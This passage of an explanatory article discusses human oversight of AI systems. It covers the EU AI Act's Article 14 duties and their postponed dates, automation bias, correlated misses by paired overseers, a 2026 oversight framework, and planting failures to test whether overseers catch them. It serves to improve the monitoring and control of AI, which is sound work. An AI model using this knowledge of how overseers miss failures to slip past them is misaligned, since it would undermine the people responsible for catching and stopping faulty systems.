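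Feedback on every report would help overseers develop reliable intuition, but when failures are rare it may also make them reluctant to report anything. Such feedback also doesn't cover the failures they missed. Deliberately planting failures can correct both problems, because it gives overseers some successes and reveals some of their misses. The main drawback of giving feedback is the time engineers need to investigate each report properly.

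### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also enable overseers to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

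These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary use of a chatbot or coding agent will mostly fall outside these categories.

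The technical standards that should explain how to comply are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under the law. The formula for joint misses applies here too. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, they will both accept 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second person should therefore not know what the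 first one decided. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers and found a further risk that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act handles automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. This duty falls on the company that develops the system, although the bias depends partly on the organisation that uses it, for example on how much time and motivation its staff have. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, because showing that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the correct decision. They suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on the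 bias.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues gives more practical detail than Article 14, though it isn't law. The researchers judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To notice a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, pick out the important cues and interpret them correctly. The framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. The researchers used it to find gaps in oversight plans for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether it helps overseers catch more failures.

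The framework covers only people with an assigned role. This makes clear who is responsible, but it leaves out many of the people who noticed failures first, such as Claude's users or the passers-by who smelled oil. An organisation that follows the framework would still need a way for outsiders to report a problem to someone who can stop the system.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

One objection to duties like those in Article 14 is that they assume an ability people may not have. Overseers may be least able to supervise the systems that work best, because they become complacent and lack practice. If they miss a failure, the organisation can blame them for something they had little chance of preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight can create an illusion of control. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the European Parliament noted during the drafting of the Act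 that keeping a human in the loop isn't always feasible.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Urging Mackworth's observers to be attentive had no effect. That experiment didn't test the kind of awareness Article 14 requires, but its result gives little reason to rely on that awareness.

The objection is strongest when a person must approve a long series of actions and has no information that the monitor lacks. It is much weaker for people like the child-welfare screeners, who had information that the faulty tool lacked. Article 14 allows for this difference. It requires measures proportionate to the risk and context, and it treats human oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met.

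A company can test whether its overseers have the necessary ability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. A checklist showing that a stop button exists, for example, doesn't show that oversight works. The company could get at least a partial answer by planting failures for overseers to catch. Overseers who caught 14 out of 14 would very probably have a hit rate above 80% on failures of that kind, provided they didn't flag everything. If they caught only two or three, the company would need to give them better information or rely on another safeguard.
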